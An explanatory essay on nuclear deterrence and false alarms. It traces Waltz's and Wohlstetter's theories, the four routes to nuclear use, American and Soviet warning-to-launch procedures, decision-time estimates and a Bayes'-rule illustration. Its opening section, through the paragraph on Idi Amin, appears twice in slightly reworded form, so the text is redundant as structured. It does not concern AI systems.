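# Human error, irrationality and the stability of nuclear deterrence: what the false-alarm record shows

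## What deterrence theory claims and what it assumes about people

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on that threat throughout the Cold War, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since August 1945, when American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The best-known explanation is that leaders do not start a nuclear war when they can see the harm it would do.

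Over the same decades, warning systems repeatedly produced *false alarms*, which are warnings of nuclear attack when no attack is under way. A radar operator might, for example, mistake a stray echo for a formation of bombers. Some false alarms, accidents and crises may be *close calls*, events that could plausibly have led to nuclear use but did not. If a commander ordered bomber crews to start their engines because of that echo, historians might well call the episode a close call, though they would probably disagree about how close it came.

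Leaders' caution is a good explanation of why none of them has chosen a nuclear war, but it is much less clear that it explains why no mistaken warning has caused one. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, the political scientists Narang and Sagan (2022) accept that nuclear weapons make their owners more careful, but they attribute the avoidance of escalation in recent crises among the newer nuclear states largely to luck. Judging how much caution explains requires knowing what deterrence theory claims.

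### From the balance of power to the balance of terror

*Balance-of-power theory*, which is older than nuclear weapons, holds that states limit each other's power so that none can dominate, which produces a rough balance. France's alliance with Russia against a stronger Germany before 1914 is a standard example. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the most influential modern version, reasoned that because no world government protects states from one another, each has to protect itself by arming or finding allies.

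Waltz thought arming was more dependable than relying on allies, because a government can judge its own forces better than it can judge whether its allies will turn up. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he pointed out that in 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90% of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60% of NATO's, so each superpower was balancing the other mostly with its own spending. He considered this two-sided world safer than one with several great powers, because each side knew where the danger lay and could measure it.

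A rough balance of forces does not guarantee peace, because both sides can still hope to win. Waltz gives the example of 1914, when Germany and France believed their forces were about even and neither tried very hard to avoid a general war.

Before nuclear weapons, states judged the balance between them by the resources each side could mobilise for a long war. That calculation became pointless once a few hydrogen bombs could paralyse a medium-sized country. *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958), an essay in the magazine *Partisan Review*, noted that people had begun to talk about a "balance of terror".

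Some theorists of the 1950s concluded that deterrence had replaced the balance of power altogether. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder disagreed in 1965. He argued that in a balance of power, each side needs enough strength to stop the other from taking territory, so the relative size of armies matters. In a balance of terror, each side needs to be able to do the other unacceptable damage even after being attacked, and a state that can do that gains little by matching its rival warhead for warhead. Snyder thought the balance of terror had been added to the older system and that the two were mixed in practice. A Soviet advance into West Germany, for instance, would have met NATO's divisions and also risked a nuclear reply.

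Two states that feel safe from all-out war may feel freer to fight small ones, an effect known as the stability-instability paradox. During a small war, a false report of a large attack is more believable.

According to *rational deterrence theory*, the balance of terror keeps the peace because a rational state will not attack if it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh what the attack could gain. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. He distinguished deterrence from defence. A fortress dissuades an attacker because the attack will fail, whereas a deterrent force dissuades even an attacker who would succeed, because retaliation would follow.

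### Why Wohlstetter called the balance delicate

By the late 1950s many people, including Winston Churchill and the leaders of both American parties, thought the balance of terror was more or less automatic, because neither side would use the bomb if both had it. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force, thought this was badly wrong. Narang and Sagan describe his January 1959 paper in the journal *Foreign Affairs* as arguably the most influential on nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

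"To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The number of weapons a country has before an attack therefore doesn't measure its ability to deter one. He examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million.

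Survival was only one of six hurdles he listed, and a retaliatory force has to clear them all. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters. The Polaris submarines then under development looked good at surviving because they could hide, but weak at receiving orders because the enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent them.

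A force that clears these hurdles is a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. Missile submarines at sea are the usual example. Such a force became the test of stability because, without it, striking first can look safer than waiting. Wohlstetter compared two states with powerful but vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, where whoever draws first lives.

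To take invented numbers, suppose a full enemy attack would do 100 units of damage, but striking first would destroy most of the enemy's vulnerable weapons and limit the damage from its reply to 40. A leader who thinks there is an even chance that the enemy is about to attack expects 50 units of damage from waiting and 40 from striking first. If the enemy instead has a secure second-strike force, its reply would do 100 units of damage even after a first strike. Striking first is then no better than waiting, even for a leader who is certain that an attack is coming.

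The second case is *crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war is near. American policymakers have mostly used "stability" in this sense. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review used "stability" and related words 49 times without defining them, mostly when discussing measures such as cutting the number of warheads on each land-based missile, which makes the missiles less tempting targets.

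The arithmetic removes a reason to shoot first out of fear, but it does not cover a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air and that it is time to carry out the threat.

### Waltz's prediction and what it rests on

Waltz argued that if mutual threat had kept the superpowers at peace, it should do the same for other states, so a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than either no spread or a rapid one. Most of his colleagues found this conclusion the hardest to accept.

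Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make it easier to judge a war correctly in advance. A state can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, but in a nuclear world it needs to be sure, and it almost never can be. In his example from 1962, American air commanders promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90% of them but would not promise 100%. Large errors in estimating the damage also stop mattering, because a leader unsure whether to expect the loss of two cities or ten has already lost interest in attacking. *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) still called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

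Waltz set three conditions for deterrence to work. A deterrent force must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be false alarms, and its weapons must be safe from accidental and unauthorised use. He therefore took error into account, but he thought states would meet these conditions because they had every reason to. His confidence rests on four assumptions about the people involved.

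Deterrence requires leaders to know who attacked them. Waltz dismissed the danger of an anonymous attack, arguing that no government could count on staying unidentified. He even suggested that a nuclear Libya would have to behave itself for fear of being blamed for someone else's strike. That may be so, but it means a victim might punish the wrong country, and countries have less reason to refrain from attacking if they may be punished anyway. The worse failure is *false warning*, in which no one has attacked and the opponent may be hit even though it did what deterrence requires.

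Deterrence theory also assumes that leaders weigh costs. Waltz assumed less here than his critics often suppose. He said nuclear peace depended on rulers' aversion to catastrophic risk and did not require them to be rational. He cited Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain once British troops looked likely to arrive. This seems to me the strongest of the four assumptions.

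## What deterrence theory claims and what it assumes about people

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on that threat throughout the Cold War, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The best-known explanation is that leaders who can see how much destruction a nuclear war would cause do not start one.

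Over the same decades, warning systems repeatedly produced *false alarms*, which are warnings of nuclear attack when no attack is under way. A radar operator might, for example, mistake a stray echo for a formation of bombers. Some false alarms, accidents and crises may also be *close calls*, meaning events that could plausibly have led to nuclear use but did not. If a commander had bomber crews start their engines because of that echo, historians might well call the episode a close call, though they would probably disagree about how close it came.

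Leaders' caution is a good explanation of why none of them has chosen a nuclear war, but a much less obvious explanation of why no mistaken warning has caused one. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, the political scientists Narang and Sagan (2022) accept that nuclear weapons make their owners more careful, but they attribute the avoidance of escalation in recent crises among the newer nuclear states largely to luck. How much caution explains depends partly on what deterrence theory claims.

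### From the balance of power to the balance of terror

*Balance-of-power theory*, which predates nuclear weapons, holds that states check each other's strength, so that none can dominate and a rough balance results. France's alliance with Russia against a stronger Germany before 1914 is a standard example. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the most influential modern version, started from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself by arming or finding allies.

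Waltz thought states could depend more on their own arms than on allies, because a government can judge its own forces better than it can judge whether its allies will turn up. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) pointed out that in 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90% of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60% of NATO's, so each superpower was balancing the other mostly with its own spending. He considered this two-sided world safer than one with several great powers, since each side knew where the danger lay and could measure it.

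None of this guarantees peace. A rough balance can still leave both sides hoping to win. Waltz's example is 1914, when Germany and France believed their forces were about even and neither tried very hard to avoid a general war.

Nuclear weapons changed how the balance between rival powers was calculated. *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958), an essay in the magazine *Partisan Review*, noted that people had begun to call the new situation a "balance of terror". The old calculation compared the resources each side could mobilise for a long war. This comparison became pointless once a few hydrogen bombs could paralyse a medium-sized country.

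Some theorists of the 1950s concluded that deterrence had replaced the balance of power. Glenn Snyder, another American political scientist, disagreed in 1965. In a balance of power, he argued, each side needs enough strength to stop the other from taking territory, so the relative size of armies matters. In a balance of terror, each side needs to be able to do the other unacceptable damage even after absorbing an attack, and a state that can do that gains little by matching its rival warhead for warhead. Snyder thought the newer system had been added to the older one and that the two mixed in practice. A Soviet advance into West Germany, for instance, would have met NATO's divisions and risked a nuclear reply.

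Two states that feel safe from all-out war may feel freer to fight small ones, a problem later writers named the stability-instability paradox. A false report of a large attack is more believable during a small war.

According to *rational deterrence theory*, the balance of terror keeps the peace because a rational opponent will not attack if it expects to lose more from retaliation than it could gain. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. He distinguished deterrence from defence. A fortress dissuades an attacker because the attack will fail, whereas a deterrent force dissuades through the threat of retaliation, even if the attack would succeed.

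### Why Wohlstetter called the balance delicate

By the late 1950s many people, including Winston Churchill, thought the balance of terror was more or less automatic, because if both sides had the bomb, neither would use it. Albert Wohlstetter thought this was badly wrong. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. Narang and Sagan describe his January 1959 paper in *Foreign Affairs* as arguably the most influential on nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

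"To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive the attack, so a count taken beforehand is the wrong measure. Wohlstetter considered a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater, he put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million.

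Survival was also only one of six hurdles on his list, and a retaliatory force had to clear them all. It had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters. The Polaris submarines then under development seemed likely to survive an attack because they could hide, but weak at receiving orders because the enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent them.

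A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and that their owner could then use to retaliate. Missile submarines at sea are the usual example. Such forces became the test of stability because, without them, each side has a reason to strike first. Wohlstetter compared two states with powerful but vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, where only the one who shoots first can expect to live.

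Invented numbers can illustrate the logic. Suppose a full enemy attack does 100 units of damage. A state that strikes first destroys most of the enemy's vulnerable weapons, so the enemy's reply does only 40. A leader who thinks there is an even chance that the enemy is about to attack then expects 50 units of damage from waiting and 40 from striking first. If the enemy instead has a secure second-strike force, its reply does 100 units of damage regardless, and striking first is no better than waiting, even for a leader who is certain the attack is coming.

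The second case is *crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. American policy has mostly used "stability" in this sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted 49 uses of "stability" and related words in the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, none of them defined. Most appear alongside measures such as cutting the number of warheads on each land-based missile, which makes each missile a less tempting target.

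The arithmetic removes a reason to shoot first out of fear, but it does not cover a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air and that it is time to carry out the threat.

### Waltz's prediction and what it rests on

Waltz reasoned that if mutual threat had kept the superpowers at peace, it should do the same for other states. He concluded, contrary to most opinion, that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than either no spread or rapid spread.

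Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the outcome of a war easier to foresee. In a conventional world a state can sensibly attack if it will probably win, but in a nuclear world it needs to be sure, and it almost never can be. He gave the example of American air commanders in 1962, who promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not promise 100%. He also argued that large errors in estimating the damage stop mattering, since a leader unsure whether to expect the loss of two cities or ten would already be deterred. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, was still calling the weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

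Waltz attached three conditions. A deterrent force must look able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be false alarms, and its weapons must be safe from accidental and unauthorised use. He therefore took error into account, but thought states would meet these conditions because they had every reason to. That confidence rests on four assumptions about the people involved.

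Deterrence assumes that leaders know who attacked them. Waltz dismissed the possibility of an anonymous attack because no government could count on staying unidentified. He even suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to behave cautiously for fear of being blamed for someone else's strike. He may be right, but this means that a victim might punish the wrong country, and countries have less reason to refrain from attacking if they may be punished either way. A false warning is a worse failure because there is no attacker at all, and an opponent that has refrained from attacking may be punished anyway.

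Leaders also have to weigh costs. Waltz assumed less about this than his critics often suppose. He held that nuclear peace depends on rulers' aversion to catastrophic risk and does not require them to be rational. He cited Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain once the arrival of British troops looked possible. This is probably the most reliable of the four assumptions, but poor judgement would undermine it. Narang and Sagan worry in particular about unaccountable dictators whose paranoia may keep them from considering the national interest.

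Control of the weapons is a harder question. "Nobody wants vulnerable, hair-trigger, accident-prone forces," Waltz wrote, and he noted that every nuclear state had so far kept control, even when its arsenal was new and crude. But a state may want a safe force and be unable to run one, and this is the main point on which Waltz and Sagan disagree in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, remarked in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) that Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a little unfair, since Waltz claimed only that nuclear war was unlikely, not impossible, but his argument does require a great deal of every organisation that handles a warhead.

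The failure here is a loss of control, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously or foolishly. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term *normal accident* for an accident that results from the structure of a complex, tightly coupled system rather than from one unusual mistake. In a *tightly coupled* system, such as a row of falling dominoes, one step follows another so fast that there is little time to notice and stop a failure. Holding a letter overnight for a second signature loosens the coupling because it leaves time to catch a mistake. A stuck valve, a misleading gauge and an operator's sensible response to the gauge can together wreck a reactor that would have survived any one of them.

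Finally, leaders need time to decide, or they may act in haste. *Decision time* is the minutes between a warning and the last moment a leader can order a launch that crews could carry out before the attack arrives. If the warning comes ten minutes into a missile's thirty-minute flight, and crews need five minutes to launch, the leader has fifteen minutes. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles on the evidence of warning sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is *ride-out*, which means absorbing an attack before deciding whether to retaliate, as a government might if it trusted its submarines to survive.

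Waltz's second condition, that states should not depend on early firing, fits slightly awkwardly with his explanation of why the Soviet Union would not attack America's land-based missiles. One of his reasons was that Moscow could not be sure the United States would fail to launch on warning. His case did not need that reason, because the United States also had thousands of warheads at sea. Still, the launch on warning that an attacker fears would also turn a false alarm into a war.

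### Four routes to nuclear use

Schelling (1960), one of the founders of deterrence theory, complained that analysts had left accidental war to the novelists, who had at least been more explicit about how it might begin. Part of the trouble is that "accidental war" covers several different things. Wohlstetter had already separated mechanical failure, the aberrations of individuals and the miscalculations of governments from a planned attack, which gives four routes:

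- *Deliberate attack*: a government chooses to strike because it expects to gain, or to lose less than it would by waiting. A surprise raid to destroy a rival's bombers on the ground would be one.
- *Inadvertent war*: the side that begins the war wrongly believes that it is under attack or about to be. A president who launches because of a faulty satellite report has started one.
- *Unauthorised launch*: someone with access to a weapon fires it without an order from the government, as a missile crew might if it could get round the safeguards.
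- *Accidental detonation*: a warhead explodes though nobody meant to use it, for example when a bomber crashes on its own runway.

There is a strong case that deterrence prevents deliberate attacks. It offers very little protection against a rogue crew or a burning aircraft, because the threat of retaliation influences neither. At most, it gives governments that fear retaliation a motive to guard their weapons well, as both Waltz and Wohlstetter said.

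Inadvertent war is the difficult case for deterrence theory. Waltz mocked the idea that Soviet leaders might attack the United States because of a revolt at home, but he allowed that it was not silly to imagine them striking because they believed an American attack was coming. His answer was that other states take care not to make a nuclear power nervous. That is a reasonable answer to fear caused by an adversary's actions, but not to fear caused by a computer fault, because the adversary does not know it needs to offer reassurance. A secure second-strike force does help, because it lets a government wait. But if the government does not wait, it carries out its retaliatory threat against an adversary that has not attacked.

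Wohlstetter saw that higher alert, dispersal and mobility protect a force from a planned attack but also raise the risk of an unintended war, though by less than they reduce the risk of a planned one. He thought some deterrent strategies were more dangerous in this respect than others. His example was the US Air Force's "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on an ambiguous warning turned back unless they received an order to go on. Under the opposite rule, they would have continued unless someone recalled them. If, again with invented figures, 500 bombers took off at each false alarm under this second rule and one crew in 10,000 missed the recall, a single alarm would carry about a 5% chance that at least one bomber flew on to its target. Over fifty alarms, the chance would pass 90%.

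Fail-safe works for bombers because they take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back. Wohlstetter noted that there was no reliable way to recall or divert a missile after launch. He therefore expected governments to demand much clearer evidence before firing missiles than before sending bombers, and to take longer to decide. That delay is a problem if the attack they fear is also coming by missile, because missiles arrive faster and leave less time for a decision.

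## How a warning of attack becomes a decision to launch

Because nobody can recall a missile, both superpowers put a chain of officers and checks between the first warning and the leader who could order a launch. The American chain is better documented because a Senate inquiry examined it after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The inquiry's report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes each stage.

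### The American chain around 1980

American satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. Radars in Greenland, England and Alaska covered intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, and the newer Pave Paws radars in Massachusetts and California covered missiles launched from submarines off the Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

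Satellites and radars can both give false reports, but the same cause rarely affects both. Sunlight reflected off the atmosphere can look like a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A falling piece of an old rocket can cause a false radar report, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Making the satellites less sensitive would have reduced false reports, but they might then have missed a real launch, so designers kept them sensitive and relied on radar as a cross-check, an arrangement called *dual phenomenology*.

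The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, sat inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and judged whether North America was under attack. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws reported directly to all four, while the other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. Officers in Nebraska could therefore compare NORAD's messages with data from some of the sensors. That comparison mattered in June 1980, when a faulty chip put non-existent missiles into NORAD's messages although no sensor had detected any.

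A single detection of a possible missile was enough for the duty officer at any of the four posts to open a *missile display conference*, a call among the posts to assess the data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director immediately contacted the sensor sites and told the other posts whether the launch threatened North America. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains that specialists also checked the signal against solar activity, intelligence reports and a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in orbit. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 on detections that might have been threatening, and only two cases went on to the next stage.

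The next stage was a *threat assessment conference*, which NORAD's commander convened if he could not rule out a threat. It brought in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could begin measures to help the forces survive. Marsh thought confirmation from the site that had made the detection was enough to convene it, whereas Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assumed that a second sensor system had to agree. A scare could also end at this stage, once the missile's path became clearer. In March 1980 the projected track of a Soviet missile fired in an exercise included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Documents released by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that the conference ended after five minutes, when analysts placed the impact in Kamchatka, in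 the Soviet Far East.

The last stage was the *missile attack conference*, which included the president. NORAD's commander would tell him whether he had high or low confidence that the attack was real, and high confidence normally required both kinds of sensor. Marsh's timelines allow for the president hearing a low-confidence report, because waiting for the radar would use up his time, but she doubted that any president would want to launch on the basis of one. No missile attack conference had met when Hart and Goldwater reported, and Barrett and colleagues knew of none by 2013.

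Only the president could order the missiles to launch. The head of Strategic Air Command could send bombers into the air to save them from destruction, but they would fly to holding points and wait for orders. A mistake at any stage before the president's order was therefore reversible, at least on the American side.

A Pentagon panel concluded in 1970 that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was in progress, or that retaliation was justified, without confirmation that warheads had exploded, according to the National Security Archive's history of launch on warning (2019). Later satellites provided better data, but the president still had to rely on a short oral summary of it.

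### How flight time sets decision time

An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Marsh worked out how the American procedures would use up that time:

- The satellites and their ground stations needed about two minutes to report a launch, and the computers half a minute to judge whether it was a threat.
- The radars needed another three to seven minutes to confirm it, depending on the missile's path.
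- NORAD's commander needed about half a minute to settle on high or low confidence.
- Sending the launch order and carrying it out took at least three minutes, and more realistically six, because Marsh allowed for shock, confusion and denial among people who had only ever done it in training.

That left the president with somewhere between 14 and 21 minutes.

A missile from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore arrived in roughly 12 minutes. The detection and launch steps took as long as before, so the president had three minutes at best. If the radar was slow to confirm the launch, the deadline for ordering retaliation passed before he had that confirmation. If the submarine was 500 miles offshore, he had no time at all. An internal Pentagon study of 1981 considered a case in which attacks on the command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface.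 It found no combination of equipment and procedures that would leave enough time to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

Marsh assumed that communications would stay intact and that everyone would be where they were supposed to be. Officials expected less time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide even in a full-scale missile attack, according to a colleague's memoir in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). His military assistant, William Odom, once heard a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

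Estimates of how long a launch takes varied almost as much, and the longer it takes, the less time the president has to decide. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas thought that passing on the order and launching would take about fifteen minutes. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said the launch itself took three minutes at most.

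### The Soviet chain

The Soviet system had similar early stages but required a different kind of proof at the end. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the system largely from the accounts of former insiders, since few documents are public.

A Soviet alarm had a label for its scale, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". It passed from the unit running the satellites or radars to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff in Moscow. Officers could evaluate the alarm along the way, although some alarms seem to have gone straight to the top, with the evaluation arriving later.

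If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he set up a conference call among the leaders on a secure network called Kavkaz. There is no reliable information on exactly who had to take part, but Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. He is almost certain that the general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

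The leaders on the call could agree to send a *preliminary command* from portable terminals, known as nuclear suitcases. In peacetime the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to transmit one but did not launch anything itself, so leaders could send it while still in doubt.

The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected to come as nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to launch only after that. A former Soviet official told Podvig that the leaders might have judged a single missile, or even a single explosion, to be a probable accident and not responded.

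A faulty satellite can produce a convincing picture of an attack. Leaders who followed the procedure would still not have launched, because they would have been waiting for nuclear explosions, which a sensor error cannot cause.

The procedure grew out of a dispute in the late 1960s, which insiders called the "small civil war", over which missiles to build. A high-level commission settled it by recommending riding out an attack before retaliating. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's website, suggests that some earlier scenarios from the 1960s left room for striking first.

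Launch on warning was poorly suited to the Soviet Union. It had no radars near the United States, so its radars detected missiles late, and satellites could confirm an attack but added little warning time. Waiting also had fewer drawbacks for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Soviet planners wanted to be able to destroy a fairly small number of targets in retaliation, and one document includes the assumption that the mobile launchers could still hit 80 targets in the United States if only 15% of them survived.

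In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to what Podvig calls launch from under attack. It strengthened its silos so that missiles could take off between explosions. The launch order still depended on detonations, but leaders no longer had to wait for the attack to finish.

Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet practice as the warning system improved. American intelligence reported to Carter that as much as 70% of the Soviet intercontinental missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. That doesn't settle the matter, because such speed would be as useful for launching after the first warheads exploded as for launching before. Podvig has the stronger case on the design of the procedure, since he can describe its steps. But the system also allowed a launch on sensor data alone, and nobody can be certain that frightened leaders would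 have kept to the slower option.

### Perimeter

If the people who can order a launch wait for explosions, the first ones might kill them. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a backup system that used special rockets to broadcast launch orders to individual silos, bypassing the commands in between.

A reserve command post could use the system only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command, nuclear explosions had been confirmed, and the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig found from Soviet documents that the system never operated automatically, although many accounts call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as firing by itself once these conditions were met. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s and considered switching it on during a period of threat and telling the Americans, so that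 killing the leadership would achieve nothing. According to Podvig, the idea had too little support among the leaders.

Someone in the chain of command would therefore still have had to assess the situation. It is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's officers had, though an earlier account from the National Security Archive calls the system "semi-automatic" and says a few officers in a bunker could launch the command rockets. However much freedom they had, a false alarm alone could not have met the conditions, because it would have produced no explosions and the leaders would still have been answering their telephones.

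### The evidence each launch posture requires

The American and Soviet launch procedures differed most in what had to happen before anyone fired, and the usual terms obscure this. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, but Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for a response that waited for confirmation.

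Marsh distinguished launch on warning from launch under attack by the evidence each requires, and Barrett and colleagues followed her. In this narrower sense, launch on warning requires a report from one kind of sensor, either satellite or radar, while launch under attack requires reports from both. Despite its similar name, the Soviet "launch from under attack" requires actual explosions. Ride-out requires them too, and delays the decision until after the attack.

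The supplement to Barrett and colleagues' article lists how many minutes leaders would have under the two postures that rely on sensors, using figures from a study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. The table gives best guesses, with pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

| Country warned | Type of missile | Launch under attack (satellite and radar) | Launch on warning (satellite or radar) |
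|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intercontinental | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States | Submarine-launched | About 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| Russia | Intercontinental | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Russia | Submarine-launched | About 0 (0 to 1) | About 0 (0 to 1) |

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes. A leader facing an intercontinental missile can wait that long, though not comfortably. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, the wait uses up all the time an American president would have, and a Russian president would have almost no time even without waiting. A leader who wants solid evidence of a submarine attack before retaliating has to be prepared to absorb the attack first.

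### What is known of current procedures

The United States can launch on warning, but its policy does not commit it to doing so. A launch-under-attack option for Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan in October 1979, and planners later added bombers and submarines. In a directive on nuclear planning, President Reagan told the military not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but also to keep Soviet planners unsure how the United States would respond. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level as a candidate and Barack Obama wanted launch under attack to play a smaller role, but neither changed the posture, and the missiles were still on high alert in 2019. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have usually played down the option and stressed the advantages of retaliating after an attack. The procedures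 inside the command posts are less certain, and Barrett and colleagues assumed in 2013 that those of the 1970s and 1980s were still broadly in place.

Russia has become more explicit. Its 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking the territories" of Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which extends the condition beyond ballistic missiles. Neither passage mentions detonations, and "reliable data" leaves open whether one kind of sensor would be enough.

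Podvig accepts that this wording clearly allows a launch based only on early-warning data, but he cautions against reading it as a description of what Russia would do. A government may publish such a statement to make an attacker less sure of success, much as Reagan's directive was meant to do, so the statement doesn't show that Russia prefers to launch on warning. He argues that the reasons the Soviet Union waited for explosions still hold, which suggests that the basic procedure has survived. That inference from geography and force structure is reasonable but unproven, and Podvig himself says today's procedure may differ in some respects.

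### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

How much confidence an alarm deserves depends on how reliable the sensors are and how likely an attack seemed beforehand. An illustrative calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that prior likelihood matters.

Suppose the chance of a false alarm on a given day is 0.005, or a little under two a year, and the chance that the system detects a real attack is 0.99. The first figure is invented but not outlandish, since NORAD told the Senate inquiry that its computers and communications might send out false data two or three times a year. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm sounds, then

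chance that the attack is real, given an alarm = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*))

On a calm day *p* might be one in a million. The alarm raises it to about one in 5,000. Over a million such days there would be about 5,000 false alarms and one real attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right.

In a grave crisis *p* might be 1 in 100. The numerator of the formula is then 0.0099 and the denominator 0.01485, so the same alarm from the same sensors raises the chance of a real attack to about 0.67. An officer who dismissed the alarm would probably be wrong, but in about one case out of three a leader who launched would be attacking a country that had not attacked.

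The result is also only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, which people make in the middle of a crisis. If the true chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000 and they took it to be 1 in 100, they would believe the alarm had a two in three chance of being real, when the actual figure was about one in six.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same figures, if both sensors gave an alarm on the same day, the chance of a real attack would still be only about 4% in calm times but more than 99% in the crisis. Real sensors also have to agree on the time and place of the launch, so matching false alarms are less likely than in this calculation and agreement is stronger evidence of an attack.

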